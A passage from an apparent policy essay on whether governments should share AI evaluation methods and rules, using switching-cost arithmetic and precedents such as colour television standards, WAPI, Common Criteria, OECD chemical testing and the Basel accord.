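Agreeing on a common minimum would not settle who writes it. An essay on the UN's AI governance talks from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that AI governance could become "an exported product". A few countries develop most of the influential models and the methods for testing them, and those methods don't always show how a model performs in other languages and societies. This resembles the complaint by Cohere's chief executive about three laboratories writing everyone's rules. The essay proposes a network of regional institutes that share reporting standards and methods while adding their own tests. That would be more work than adopting an American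 or British manual, but it would let African testers correct the methods they use.

State discretion doesn't always protect high standards. New York and Illinois used it to add duties beyond those in California's rules, while Colorado used it to scale back its own rules. The pressure on Colorado came from a developer and the federal government, not from a neighbouring state with weaker rules, so Colorado's decision is poor evidence that states compete for companies by lowering standards.

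Whether states will compete probably depends on how easily a developer can escape their rules. A developer that moves its headquarters out of California still has to follow Californian law to serve Californians. If compliance costs $20 million a year, the developer will pay it to stay in a market that brings in $2 billion but not one that brings in $10 million. Large markets can therefore keep strict rules more easily than small ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warns that some services may leave states where compliance is too hard.

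If rules on training and on a company's internal use of its models apply only where the work takes place, they are easier to escape. A developer can train in another country, and a government that wants the data centre has a reason to require less information. A common minimum would help most with these rules.

### The same dispute inside the United States

The White House favors national discretion internationally but wants a single rule within the United States. Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. The March framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the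 commission has no power to override state law. None of these measures is a statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump's two positions can be consistent, because voters in all fifty states elect Congress and federal courts can settle disputes between a state and the national government. No world legislature has that kind of mandate. But at both levels his administration argues mainly for keeping regulation light, which is not a reason for one level rather than another to make the rules.

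Industry has a more practical case for one rule. Schruers points to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Such conflicts are harder to handle than duplicate paperwork, because a company can't meet both duties. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, so the figure is a very poor measure of what it costs to comply with many different state laws.

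The state politicians who oppose a broad federal override of state AI laws would still let Washington regulate some AI risks. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes a bipartisan proposal from November 2026 in which Washington would handle national and international risks and the states would govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee. Fiefia would similarly leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Those risks can also cross national borders, so his reason for involving Washington is also a reason for national governments to cooperate, although they have no shared legislature through which to do it.

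The FRONTIER Act, the House bill discussed earlier, shows how hard it is to write the compromise. A June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, later outlined a version that would spare stronger state laws, which she calls "floor preemption". Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

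With a federal floor, somebody would still have to decide whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one. If the federal law required a government test before release and Illinois required a yearly audit instead, neither would be plainly stronger. A floor would also leave companies with some of the differences between state rules that they wanted to escape.

### How trade law divides the matter

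The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) treats the level of protection separately from the method of achieving it. Its preamble says that no country should be prevented from protecting human life or health at the level it considers appropriate, provided that it doesn't discriminate unfairly or disguise protectionism as safety. But a government must base its binding technical rules for products on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose.

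The agreement has a similar duty for procedures that check whether products comply, and it lists national security among the reasons for departing from international guidance. A government that follows an international standard for a purpose such as safety or national security also gains some legal protection, because other members must presume, unless someone shows otherwise, that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

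Suppose ISO finishes its document on testing systems that generate text, and Japan then requires safety tests for talking toys. Japan would have to base its tests on the relevant parts of ISO's method unless it had a good reason not to. It could still choose its own pass mark, because the ISO document is not meant to set one.

It is much less clear that the TBT Agreement reaches a frontier model that people use over the internet, because the agreement covers goods and excludes services. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by the WTO secretariat, describes developing and implementing AI as essentially a computer service. Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), whose main duties on market access and equal treatment apply only to the sectors each member has listed. Of 141 lists of commitments, 84 include computer services and only 53 cover the whole sector.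 A car or medical device with a built-in model is a product, a hosted chatbot is probably a service, and downloadable weights are hard to classify.

Even for goods, the agreement may not cover every AI rule. A duty to report training compute counts as a technical regulation only if it concerns a product's characteristics or the way it was made, and lawyers could argue either way. A test with no pass mark may also fall outside the agreement, because it doesn't obviously check compliance with anything. The agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. NAAIMES has ten members, so its guidance probably wouldn't count as an international standard unless it opened membership to the rest or ISO adopted the text.

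The agreement also makes national governments responsible for rules written by their states and provinces. If California's AI product rules breached the agreement, other countries could complain to the federal government, which would have to take reasonable measures to get California to comply. That would give the White House another argument for overriding state laws.

*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the EU's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with both the GATS and the TBT Agreement. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers WTO rules poorly suited to AI and would prefer governments to put AI rules into trade and digital agreements between smaller groups of countries. This seems right for frontier models, since the TBT Agreement may never apply to them directly. The agreement is still a useful model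 because it pushes governments towards a common method while letting each decide how much risk to accept.

### What each argument counts against

| Argument | Shared measurement | Shared thresholds or consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Methods are immature | Counts against fixed procedures, not against common units or disclosure lists | Counts against thresholds based on test scores |
| Different rules produce evidence | Counts in favour, because comparison needs common measures | Counts against |
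| Voters should choose the risks | Counts against only where the scoring depends on political or moral values | Counts against |
| Some tests are secret | Counts against sharing questions and some results | Counts against only where outsiders would need secret results to check compliance |
| A common rule may be low or captured | Counts against tests written by a few countries or companies | Counts against, unless the rule is only a minimum |

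The most serious objection to shared measurement is capture. Even a government with full power to set its own thresholds could make bad decisions if the common test missed dangers its people faced.

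## How do separate national systems turn into standards disputes?

A government that keeps its own rules for now can usually join a common standard later, but joining tends to get harder the longer it waits. Suppose two governments separately develop tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Their engineers pick different tasks and scoring rules, mostly because they never spoke. Each government then trains inspectors on its own test, names the test in its regulations and accumulates past scores. A few years later, developers complain about having to run both tests, or an attack crosses a border and officials find that they can't compare their records. Both governments now want a common test, but each wants the other to be the one to switch.

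Economists call what the governments have built around their tests an installed base, and what they would have to spend or give up to change it a switching cost. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, writes about buyers and sellers, but his account also applies to inspectors. A switching cost arises whenever someone makes an investment that is only good for one supplier and would have to repeat it for another. He also describes network effects, in which each user of a product gains as more people adopt it, as with telephones. Together, switching costs and network effects make early choices matter a lot, because everyone who comes later has to take those choices into account.

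The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Klemperer argues that in the 1800s there was clearly a chance that somebody would later invent a better layout, and that it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. He doesn't claim that a rival layout is better. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis dispute both the keyboard story and the importance of network effects in general, though Klemperer thinks their view of network effects is probably a minority one. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a longer survey he wrote with Farrell, adds that lock-in can keep customers with a supplier even when they could have predicted that another would become more efficient.

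### When does switching stop being worthwhile?

Suppose two blocs of countries have separate standards. Whenever they join, each gains 2 a year for five years, or 10 in all. One bloc has to switch, and its cost is 3 for every year the blocs have spent apart. (The units are invented, as before.)

| Years apart | Cost of switching | Switching bloc's gain | Both blocs' gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
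| 3 | 9 | 10 | 20 | The bloc switches unaided |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 20 | It needs a payment of at least 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 10 | 20 | It needs a payment of at least 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 10 | 20 | No payment makes the switch worthwhile |

After seven years, the other bloc would have to pay 11 to receive 10.

The blocs may not settle the matter in the third year, even though both would gain from doing so. If both have built at the same rate, either could be the one to switch, and the bloc that switches gains 1 while the other gains 10. Each therefore has a strong reason to hold out, as in the bargaining models described earlier. Here, though, a year of holding out also adds 3 to the cost of switching, so after that year neither bloc will switch without compensation.

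This kind of lock-in isn't always permanent, because the event that starts the dispute can also make it worth settling. If trade or a shared danger raised the value of joining to 5 a year for each bloc, a bloc would switch without help even after seven years (25 against 21).

A converter, a device or procedure that translates between standards, tends to keep the blocs on separate standards. Suppose a cheap converter gives each bloc 1.5 of the 2 a year it would gain from a common standard. Switching would then add only 0.5 a year for each bloc, or 5 for both over five years. That covers the cost of switching after one year apart (3) but not after two (6). The blocs are better off than they would be without the converter, but they will probably keep their separate standards.

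### Colour television

European governments had already failed to agree on black-and-white television. After the Second World War, Britain returned to its pre-war standard of 405 lines, France adopted 819 lines in 1948, and most of their neighbours preferred 625. The International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR) was responsible for recommending a common standard. *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets’ market in France (1948-1985)* quotes the committee's experts, who met in London in 1950, only five years after the war ended. They concluded that they could not agree unanimously because many countries already had services on different standards and the public already owned a great number of sets.

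Colour television gave them a second chance to agree on a common standard. The United States had adopted the NTSC system in 1953, and most of the committee's members expected Europe to follow. But the French inventor Henri de France patented an alternative, SECAM, in 1956. Walter Bruch of the German company Telefunken presented a third system, PAL, in November 1962, after several visits to the French company's laboratories. *Europe*, a report on the contest in Time magazine, put the difference between the systems at only 5 per cent of the parts.

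According to Crane's *TV technology and government policy*, France wanted royalties, exports and a colour television industry that did not depend on the United States. Its government had recently failed to keep an independent computer industry and did not want to repeat that failure. French officials also saw advantages in separate standards. Philippe Olivier, an adviser to the information minister, warned in February 1965 that German factories made sets for 25 to 30 per cent less than French ones. If both countries used the same system, he wrote, French manufacturers would face direct competition with no tariffs or quotas to protect them. By that reasoning, French factories would have been exposed even if both countries had adopted SECAM, the French system, though royalties would have offset some of the loss.

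This makes the dispute harder to resolve than the "battle of the sexes" game, in which both players would rather settle on either option than fail to coordinate. French manufacturers may well have preferred incompatible standards to sharing PAL.

West German manufacturers were strong exporters and had less to fear from a shared market. At first they leaned towards NTSC, which engineers had already tested in normal use, and they worried about paying fees on two sets of patents. Bruch won them over in 1964, partly by promising a licence fee of 0.3 per cent of the net invoice price.

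The Americans hoped to sell NTSC abroad, but their government restricted exports of the recording head in video recorders. Foreign broadcasters who bought the system couldn't be sure they would be able to record anything, and Crane thinks this gave them another reason not to depend on American technology. She writes that the restriction rested mainly on a mistaken belief that the Defense Department had paid to develop the recorders. Washington lifted it too late, on the eve of the committee's vote. Crane was arguing for more government support for American television technology, so she may overstate how easily NTSC could have won.

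On 22 March 1965, shortly before the committee met in Vienna, France and the Soviet Union signed the treaty recorded in the United Nations' *Agreement on cooperation in the field of colour television* (2000). Olivier later explained that the treaty was meant to bring in the other socialist countries, including East Germany, which would put pressure on West Germany and break up the PAL camp. The plan brought in East Germany but did not break up the PAL camp.

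In Vienna, 22 delegations voted for SECAM, 12 for PAL and 6 for NTSC, while 3 gave no opinion. At the committee's next meeting, in Oslo in July 1966, only 3 delegations chose a compromise that was technically closer to PAL and NTSC. West Germany and Britain objected that it was still at the laboratory stage, and they wanted to start colour broadcasts in autumn 1967. The committee could not have made them wait, because it could only recommend a standard.

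Most of Western Europe adopted PAL. France, the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and many French-speaking countries elsewhere adopted SECAM, and North America and Japan kept NTSC.

France both gained and lost from the split. *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)* cites an estimate that SECAM patents earned 500 million francs on 100 million francs of research, partly because PAL used many of them. Imports made up only 6 per cent of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19 per cent in 1976. But the export market was disappointing because the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe built their own sets and paid no licence fees. France's share of television exports among nine Western European countries fell from 3.4 per cent in 1964 to 2.1 per cent in 1982.

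French viewers probably paid for some of this protection, though it is hard to say how much. In 1967, television sets retailed for 80 per cent more in France than in West Germany. That gap doesn't measure the cost of SECAM, since colour was only just arriving. Much of it may have come from the older 819-line standard, which made a set 25 to 30 per cent more expensive than one with 625 lines. French broadcasters also had to keep the old signal on their first channel for many years, because sets lasted about ten years and their owners would otherwise have lost the programmes.

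Converters made incompatible television standards less of a problem. In the early 1950s, British and French broadcasters exchanged programmes using a machine that converted one line standard to the other. By 1975, cheaper circuits had allowed Philips's French subsidiary to build colour sets that could receive both PAL and SECAM, so viewers who owned one had little reason to care which standard their government had chosen.

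### China's standard for Wi-Fi security

Early Wi-Fi used weak encryption that attackers could easily break. In August 2001, China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group to write a better scheme, which became known as WAPI. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) traces the dispute over it, using Chinese and foreign records and interviews with seven experts in China.

On 26 November 2003, Chinese agencies announced that all wireless network equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to comply with WAPI from 1 December. The agencies treated the encryption algorithm as a national secret and gave it to eleven Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to obtain WAPI through a production agreement with one of those companies, many of which were its competitors.

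Foreign companies used a six-month grace period to organise against the mandate. They objected partly to the cost, but they also feared that joint production would reveal their designs. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping equipment to China after 1 June 2004. Intel said in April that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. In March, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative had written to two Chinese vice-premiers, calling the mandate a dangerous precedent for using standards as a trade barrier. The Chinese group replied that setting a standard for China's own market and security was a matter of national sovereignty.

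China was in a weak position to carry out the mandate because its own companies had no good alternative to Wi-Fi to sell. Only one of them, Founder, had certified products, and two ministry officials said that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and cost too much to produce.

The two governments reached a settlement on 21 April 2004. China suspended the mandate indefinitely and agreed to revise the standard and take part in international work on wireless encryption. The United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the WTO. These promises resemble the payment in the worked example, although the meeting dealt with seven issues and it isn't clear which concession was made in return for which.

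China then tried to have WAPI adopted as an international standard, in competition with 802.11i, a stronger security standard from the US-based engineering association IEEE. Three of China's five representatives could not get US visas for the first meeting, in Florida. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out.

During the ballot, IEEE told voters that more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i and that customers were adding over 275,000 Wi-Fi devices a day. When voting closed in March 2006, 24 of 31 countries had supported 802.11i and 8 of 30 had supported WAPI. China appealed, accusing IEEE of intimidation and conspiracy. Some other members also noticed how hard IEEE had lobbied.

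The installed base helped IEEE, but so did distrust of WAPI. Some members complained that China had developed WAPI in relative secrecy and had not disclosed parts of it, including the algorithm. They couldn't rule out a hidden way of reading encrypted material. China declassified the algorithm in January 2006, only weeks before the ballot closed. Gao considers WAPI the more advanced technology and may be right, but foreign governments had little chance to check this before voting.

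China continued to support WAPI through public procurement, telling government offices in December 2005 to give priority to domestic wireless technology. It submitted WAPI to ISO again in 2010 and withdrew it in 2011.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the French and Chinese results. Hardly anybody in Europe owned a colour set in 1965, so SECAM had little existing equipment to displace. WAPI arrived when Wi-Fi was already spreading quickly, and a country that chose it would have had to replace or adapt equipment already in use. China's huge market gave it some bargaining power, but not enough to offset this disadvantage.

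### Railway gauges and late conversion

Governments and companies can convert a very large amount of existing equipment to a new standard if the gain is big enough. In the 1860s, North American railways had nine regions with their own usual track gauge, the distance between the rails. To carry freight from one region to another, railways had to move it to a different train or change the wheels. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, railways in the American South converted 13,000 miles of track to a gauge that matched the rest of the country. They belonged to a cartel, which helped them agree on a date and recover their investment. The cartel also kept freight prices where they were, so customers got little of the saving.

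The railways converted more than twenty years after the confusion was at its worst. The installed base had grown by then, but running trains straight through had also become more valuable, as in the variant of the worked example where joining is worth 5 a year.

Not every railway has converted. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes the remaining breaks of gauge at national borders, and inside India and Australia, as expensive burdens on commerce. *Standard gauge*, by the freight operator Rail Cargo Group, says technology has made the extra expense fairly small. The company sells transport across these borders, so it has a reason to play down the problem, but the two accounts may also describe different routes. Workers once had to unload the freight at a break of gauge, but a modern wagon can change its running gear instead. The expense is tolerable compared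 with the prohibitive cost of rebuilding a national network.

### What is hardening in AI?

The table separates what governments and companies have done by late 2026 from inferences about how hard those arrangements would be to change later. The inferences are weak because most of the arrangements are new and few governments have had to give one up.

| Part of the system | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
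| Legal definitions | The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP; three American states and South Korea use 10^26 | A common threshold would require changes to several laws |
| Accredited testers | Illinois requires outside audits from 2028; three American laboratories plan to certify auditors | Auditors will lose work or need retraining if the rules change |
| Private test sets | NIST tests some models on data that developers never see; the US plans classified benchmarks | Other countries will have to build their own |
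| Reporting systems | The EU and the American states define a reportable incident differently | Old records will be hard to merge |
| Chip supplies | US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy | Developers and inspectors will learn to work with different hardware |

Legal definitions are easy to change at first. New York rewrote its law before it took effect and before developers had organised their compliance around the old text. The same change in 2030 would affect several years of filings and published safety frameworks. A definition is also harder to change where only a legislature can amend it, as in California.

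AI testing is barely a profession yet, but if certification becomes common, auditors may lobby to keep the rules they know. They will have paid for their training, and recognizing foreign certificates would expose them to new competitors.

Private test sets look like the most serious of the five. A government can convert a compute report if the developer lists each stage of training separately, much as a line converter changed a British television picture into a French one. It can often rescore a test if the tester has kept the model's answers. But it cannot convert or rescore a result based on questions it has never seen. WAPI's opponents at ISO raised a similar problem with its secret algorithm. If a ministry responds to secret American tests by creating its own, it will have more to abandon later.

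Existing incident records also make it harder to move to a common definition later. If the EU and California agreed on one definition of a serious incident in 2031, each would have to reclassify five years of reports or accept that its new figures were not comparable with the old ones. Many reports could not be reclassified because they would lack the facts needed under the new definition.

Separation has gone furthest in chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that China might be able to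 buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

Four days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy with a licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that they were trying to build "their own chip stack", though they were probably many years behind. Bessent had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and buyers may have had other reasons to hold back. Still, the situation he described resembles that of American video recorders in the 1960s. Export limits can persuade other countries to develop alternatives, even when the restricted product is better.

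Developers could still count compute the same way if China and the United States used separate chips, because a floating-point operation is the same on both. Checking the count would be harder, because foreign inspectors might know little about how fast the chips were or how heavily the developer had used them. Separate chips would be a bigger problem for proposals to have chips record their own activity. If Chinese developers mostly use Chinese chips, a recording system built into Nvidia's products would miss most of their computing. China would have to install a compatible system, and each side would have to trust the other's engineers.

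### Tests are cheaper to replace than television sets

The best objection to all this is that AI tests are mostly software, so changing them doesn't require replacing physical equipment. A laboratory can install another country's public benchmark in an afternoon and run it alongside its own. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The strongest models are already at or near the limits of ARC-AGI-3 (with one harness) and of METR's tasks. Governments will have to replace such tests anyway, and they could choose a common one each time.

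Suppose, in the worked example, that each year's investment of 3 loses its value after two years. The cost of switching then never rises above 6, so a bloc that gains 10 would always be willing to switch without help. Each bloc would still prefer the other to switch, but holding out would do no lasting damage.

Laws, auditors and incident records last longer than benchmarks. If a third of each year's investment were permanent and the rest expired after two years, the cost of switching from the second year on would be 4 plus 1 for each year the blocs had been apart. A bloc would then switch without payment after up to five years (a benefit of 10 against a cost of 9), and a payment could still persuade it to switch after up to fifteen (20 against 19). These limits are longer than the three and six years that apply if nothing expires. The one-third is a guess, and the true share could be much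 higher for a government that writes its test procedure into law.

Rapid change is also a traditional argument against fixing standards early. Besen and Johnson (1986), in *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry*, advised against mandatory standards while the technologies were changing rapidly, and thought the case for a mandate was weakest where a technology had widely varying uses. AI fits both descriptions. But their advice applies to national mandates as much as to international ones. If ten governments each write a different test into law while the methods are still changing, they risk lock-in without gaining comparable results.

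Easy conversion between national systems also does little good if someone benefits from keeping them different. France had reasons to prefer its own colour television system even though French and German engineers could have agreed on most of the set's design. A government might similarly keep a national AI test because foreign developers find it hard to pass. There is little direct evidence of this so far, and a government could have honest reasons for a difficult test. Other countries could get some evidence of its motives by asking whether it would accept the same test run by a foreign laboratory.

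## When have countries accepted each other's test results?

Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety tests on chemicals. A company can therefore test a new pesticide once and use most of the data in several markets. Governments have also recognised each other's security certificates for computer products since the late 1990s. These two arrangements are the closest precedents for sharing AI evaluations. In 1988, twelve countries agreed on one way to measure bank capital. That agreement is more like compute reporting, because each bank calculates a number from its own records and its legal duties depend on the result.

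### Security certificates for computer products

In the 1980s the US Defense Department tested computer products against the Orange Book, a set of criteria it first published in 1983. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands merged their national criteria into a European set, ITSEC, around 1990, and Canada published its own in 1993. A company that wanted to sell one operating system to all these governments could face three evaluations. The results were also hard to compare, because the Orange Book gave one grade for both a product's security features and how thoroughly evaluators had checked them, while the Europeans graded the two separately.

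The six governments ended the split by writing a new text together, the Common Criteria, so none had to adopt a rival's criteria in full. It appeared in 1996 and became an ISO standard in 1999. It kept the European practice of specifying a product's security functions separately from the level of assurance that they work. From an American draft it took the protection profile, a list of requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls.

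In an evaluation, the vendor first writes down what the product should protect and against whom. It then pays a licensed laboratory to check those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluations have seven standard levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. At EAL 2 the laboratory relies mostly on tests and outline design documents, while at EAL 4 it also examines source code. The levels measure how thorough the evaluation was, so a product with a higher level isn't necessarily safer.

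Under the agreement of SOG-IS (1999), a group of European security officials, member governments recognise a certificate if the evaluators worked "in a duly professional manner" and used agreed, public criteria. A wider arrangement, Common Criteria (2000), followed in May 2000. The signatories that agreed to accept foreign certificates included Finland's finance ministry and several bodies with secrets of their own to protect, such as Norway's defence command and the signals-intelligence agencies of Australia and New Zealand.

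Other members decided whether to accept a country's certificates partly by sending experts to observe its certification body handling a real evaluation, and they repeated such checks every few years. Countries without laboratories could join too. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* separates members that produce certificates from those that only agree to recognise them. Countries that only recognise certificates benefit from evaluations they didn't have to organise, but they have little say in how well other countries do them.

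Countries kept the right to decide for themselves which certificates to accept for the most sensitive uses. The EU's *Council Recommendation of 7 April 1995* called common criteria fundamental to mutual recognition, but left member states' national security rules untouched. An exception in the SOG-IS agreement also released a member from the duty to recognise a certificate for one particular application, without affecting that duty for other applications. A defence ministry could thus accept a foreign certificate for its office firewalls but refuse it for a classified network.

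Deeper evaluations put more strain on the arrangement because they depend more on the evaluators' judgement, so two laboratories could award the same level after rather different work. In September 2014, when membership had roughly doubled, the members replaced the arrangement, which had covered evaluations up to EAL 4, with a narrower one. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information-security office (BSI), describes the new limits. Members now recognise evaluations up to EAL 2, plus checks on how a vendor repairs flaws. They go further only if the product follows a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. A vendor can still pay for an EAL 4 evaluation, but without such a profile other members need only recognise the EAL 2 part.

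A smaller group of countries kept deeper recognition under the separate European agreement. BSI reports that the national bodies of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands were the first to have their smart-card certificates recognised in a special category. The European Union has since built its own certification scheme on that agreement. The four countries were dealing with one kind of product, and their experts could compare methods of attack in detail, which would be much harder for thirty countries and every kind of software.

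China and Russia based national standards on the ISO text but did not join the recognition arrangement. They could use the same written criteria as Germany, but Germany had no duty to accept their certificates. Countries could easily adopt ISO's planned document on testing AI systems in the same way, without any duty to accept each other's results.

### Safety tests on chemicals

Governments began to require safety data on new chemicals in the 1970s, and the OECD started work on common tests before most governments had much experience with their own. Its 1981 decision, quoted in slides from the oil-refining industry's research body Concawe, requires each member country to accept test data from other members' laboratories for use in protecting people and the environment. This applies only if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines, of which there are about 150, and its principles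 of good laboratory practice.

A guideline might specify how many rats to use, what dose to give them and what to measure. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory runs the study. Staff have to write a plan beforehand, keep the raw data and let a separate unit check the work, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened to each rat. The rules grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American inspectors found that commercial laboratories had invented or falsified results that regulators had relied on.

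Suppose a laboratory in India tests a pesticide that its maker also wants to sell in Japan. An Indian authority inspects the laboratory, and experts from other countries check how well the authority does this. Japan then has to accept the data, but it assesses the risk itself and can still ban the pesticide. In the terms used earlier for AI rules, the countries share the measurement and the procedure, but each sets its own threshold and consequences.

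Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join in stages its system for accepting test data. A newcomer must first accept members' data, and members accept the newcomer's data only after evaluating its inspectors. The non-members Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had completed the process by 2019. The one-way stage puts newcomers at a disadvantage, but it spares members from relying on laboratories that nobody has checked.

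OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals saves more than €309 million a year. This covers the whole programme, though nearly all the savings come from tests that companies don't have to repeat. Pesticides account for about two thirds. In 2018 companies introduced about 11 new pesticides, at €21.5 million of testing each, in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumed that without common rules, each region after the first would have refused 35 per cent of the data, so the yearly saving was

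11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

The estimate is only as reliable as the 35 per cent figure, which comes from a survey of the companies that benefit. The OECD considers that figure conservative, since a country with its own methods might well refuse more than a third of foreign data. But if it were 20 per cent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The estimate also assumes that each company would have sold its product in all those regions anyway.

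Its cost figure of €8.4 million a year covers the OECD's staff and the time and travel of delegates to 42 meetings, but not what laboratories spend on good laboratory practice or what governments spend on inspecting them. Counting those costs would reduce the net saving but probably not eliminate it. The OECD estimates that the common rules also spare about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone, partly because regulators also accept predictions based on similar chemicals.

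Companies pay for the tests, so they gain most directly when they don't have to repeat them. But the system changes slowly. Before countries adopt a new guideline, several laboratories usually have to show that they get the same result with it, which can take years. A better test may therefore exist long before anyone is required to accept its results.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners can lose before its depositors lose any. In the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), supervisors from twelve countries agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank calculated its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight that rose with its risk, then adding up the results.

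A bank might, for example, have held $100 million each in its own government's bonds (weighted at zero), home mortgages (50 per cent) and company loans (100 per cent). Its risk-weighted assets would have been $150 million, so it would have needed $12 million of capital. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning shares and published reserves.

National supervisors could still set a higher minimum, decide which kinds of supplementary capital to count, and give government bonds a low weight instead of zero. At a weight of 10 per cent, the bank in the example would need $12.8 million. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision expected such differences to have a negligible effect, which seems optimistic for a bank with many bonds. Still, *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) found that national choices changed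 what banks were worth without systematically favouring any country's banks.

The accord's most important concession let banks count 45 per cent of their hidden gains on shares as supplementary capital. Japanese banks had big hidden gains because they owned large amounts of other companies' shares and recorded them at the original purchase price, even as prices rose. A hidden gain of 20 billion yen added 9 billion yen of capital, as long as the bank had enough core capital to match it. If share prices then fell and halved the gain, the bank lost 4.5 billion yen of capital, enough to support about 56 billion yen of company loans.

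Japanese share prices began to fall in 1990. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that over the next few years banks with lower capital ratios tended to cut lending and issue more debt of a kind that counted as capital. In 1998 Japan's parliament also let banks count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on land as capital. The Committee had refused in 1988 to count such gains on bank premises, but it had no legal power to stop Japan.

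Members did not inspect one another at first. The Committee promised to "monitor and review" how countries applied the accord, but according to Walter's *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, implementation got little attention until the Asian crises of the late 1990s. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank then began to assess implementation.

Scholars disagree about who lost from the accord. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians proposed it to solve a problem at home and to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. On their account, the accord offered no joint gains, and other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial power to remove the status quo as an option. In the bargaining model, this amounts to lowering the other side's payoff from no deal. Singer (2004), in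 *Capital Rules*, also uses domestic politics to explain why some regulators campaign for common rules and others resist them.

Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, agrees that the accord was meant to remove Japanese banks' advantage in funding costs, but concludes that it failed to do so. He estimated that shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63 per cent, while the effect on shareholders elsewhere was not statistically significant. Quillin, who studied how Japan carried out the accord, challenges the claim that the United States designed it to hold Japanese banks back, because Japan contributed much to the final draft.

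These findings conflict less than they seem to. Oatley and Nabors explain what American policymakers wanted, while Wagster measured what investors thought Japan had gained. The United States may have sought a transfer and then conceded much of it in the rule on hidden gains. But investors valued that concession before the share prices it depended on collapsed, so the 31.63 per cent figure doesn't measure the accord's eventual cost to Japan. The cost may also have depended more on the bank than on the country. *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* (1990) found that bank shares generally fell when the Committee announced its plan, and fell most at banks short of capital.

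*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) reports that the United States and Britain agreed on the rule between themselves, and the other Committee members adopted it with minor changes. Market pressure then led countries outside the Committee to copy it, because a bank under laxer rules looked like a riskier partner. By 1994, 92 per cent of 129 countries surveyed said they used similar risk weights.

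Copying the formula did not guarantee sound banks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that common capital rules achieved either of the accord's aims, safer banks and fairer competition. Poorer countries have adopted the later, more complex standards selectively. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) reports that some kept the simple rules of the 1980s because politicians wanted to go on directing credit, regulators doubted they could run the new system, or small local banks objected.

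### Which conditions recur?

The three histories suggest seven conditions that might make agreement easier.

| Condition | Computer security | Chemical tests | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
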